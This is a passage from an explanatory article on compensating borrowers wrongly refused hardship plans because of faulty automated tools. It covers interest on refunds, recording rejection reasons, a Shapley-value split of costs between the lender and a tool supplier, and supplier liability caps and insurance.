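| Approval | Name of the person who approved the payment, and the date |
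| Contact and payment | Letter sent 18 January 2027; no reply; paid 1 March 2027 after the account name matched |
| Appeal | None so far; any objection, new evidence and outcome to go here |

The interest is 8% a year without compounding, the rate PPI firms used. By 1 March 2027 the six fees had been outstanding for 11 to 16 months each, 81 months in total, so the interest is £25 × 0.08 / 12 × 81 = £13.50.

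If the calculator used the wrong interest rate, the lender can use the version number to find and correct every payment. If the assumption about extra interest turns out to be too generous, the lender shouldn't ask for the overpayment back, because the borrower accepted it in good faith and had no part in the mistake.

The lender should also record why it left people out. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *ASIC remediates remediation expectations with new RG 277* observes that firms often document these decisions badly and then struggle to defend them to the regulator. Recording a coded reason for each rejection would save work too. When PPI firms had to reopen 2.5 million complaints, they could have used such codes to find the rejections that relied on a bad argument and review those first.

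### Who pays when several companies share the fault

The hardship lender wrote the faulty Income Guide, so it should bear that cost itself. Even if the statement reader, a tool from another company, had also been missing part of some borrowers' wages, the lender should still pay borrowers in full and argue with the supplier afterwards. Borrowers chose neither the tool nor the model, and usually have no contract with the companies that made them. For PPI, the FCA similarly proposed making lenders responsible for high undisclosed commission even if another firm had sold the policy.

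To divide the bill, the lender can re-run the affected cases with each fault on its own and then with both. Imagine these results:

| Faults present | Loss to borrowers |
|---|---|
| Income Guide only | £600,000 |
| Statement reader only | £200,000 |
| Both | £1,000,000 |

The two separate losses add up to £800,000. The other £200,000 comes from borrowers who could have afforded a plan despite either fault alone, but not despite both. If the companies split that part equally, the lender bears £700,000 and the tool supplier £300,000. This split is the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing a joint result. The method also works when either fault alone would have caused a refusal, where each company could otherwise say that its own fault made no difference.

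The same test can include the model supplier by re-running the cases with a model that doesn't make the error. But these figures measure cause, not blame. The lender should bear more of the cost if it used the tool after the supplier had warned that it misread certain statements, and less if the supplier knew and kept quiet. Version numbers, stored tool responses and dated warnings are the evidence for deciding who was to blame.

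How much the lender can recover from the supplier may depend more on their contract than on the evidence. In English law, someone who compensates a victim can claim a contribution from others who are liable for the same damage, but the supplier may have owed the borrowers no legal duty. Many software contracts also limit the supplier's liability to the fees the customer has paid. If the lender pays £50,000 a year for the statement reader and the limit is one year's fees, it can recover at most £50,000 of the £300,000. Before launch, the lender should negotiate a higher limit for redress and a duty on the supplier to keep and hand over the relevant records.

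A right to recover money is also worth little if the other company has failed. Britain's Financial Services Compensation Scheme pays customers when a financial firm can't, and charges the cost to the rest of the industry. According to the National Audit Office, the scheme paid £898 million for mis-selling between 2010 and 2015 and recovered an estimated £146 million, though recoveries often arrive years later. The scheme blamed part of the shortfall on inadequate professional insurance. Some policies excluded payments to the scheme if the insured firm failed. The hardship lender should therefore read its suppliers' insurance policies before relying on them.
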